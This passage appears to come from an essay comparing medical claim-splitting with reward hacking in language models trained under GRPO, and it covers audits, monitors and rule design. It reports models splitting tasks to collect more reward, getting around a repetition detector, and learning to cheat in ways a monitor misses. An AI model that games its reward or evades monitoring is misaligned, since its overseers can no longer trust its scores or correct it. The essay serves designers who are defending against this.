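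### Audits work differently on a policy

A laboratory owner who reads about a competitor's settlement may stop splitting bills before anyone investigates, whereas an agent in training learns from the penalties its own attempts receive. Each penalty can be more effective in training because all later attempts come from the same policy. But under GRPO, a larger penalty can't make up for rare checks.

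An announced audit might deter a reward-seeking model, since it acts on what it expects the grader to reward, but only if it believes the announcement. Højmark and colleagues trained their models on documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognize such a statement as a test.

METR also warns that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring function and then fixing them. Medicare also uses audits this way when it turns their findings into new payment rules. So audits can still be useful in training, even where the threat of a fine doesn't carry over from medicine.

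### Where medicine tells a designer to look

The evidence from medical payment is more useful for predicting where splitting will appear. Splitting is possible when whoever does the work also decides how to divide it and is paid or rewarded separately for each piece. Some laboratories and some language models split their work when they had this opportunity.

The evidence from medical payment also suggests how splitting will continue after a rule is added to stop it. Providers can override a claim edit with a modifier or move work outside what a bundled payment covers. Language models have likewise found ways around a repetition detector. A designer who adds a rule against splitting should therefore check the rule's exceptions and any work it doesn't count, such as tool calls by helper agents.

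Those checks won't cover everything, because a model may try things that no doctor would, such as answering a math problem with a birthday greeting.
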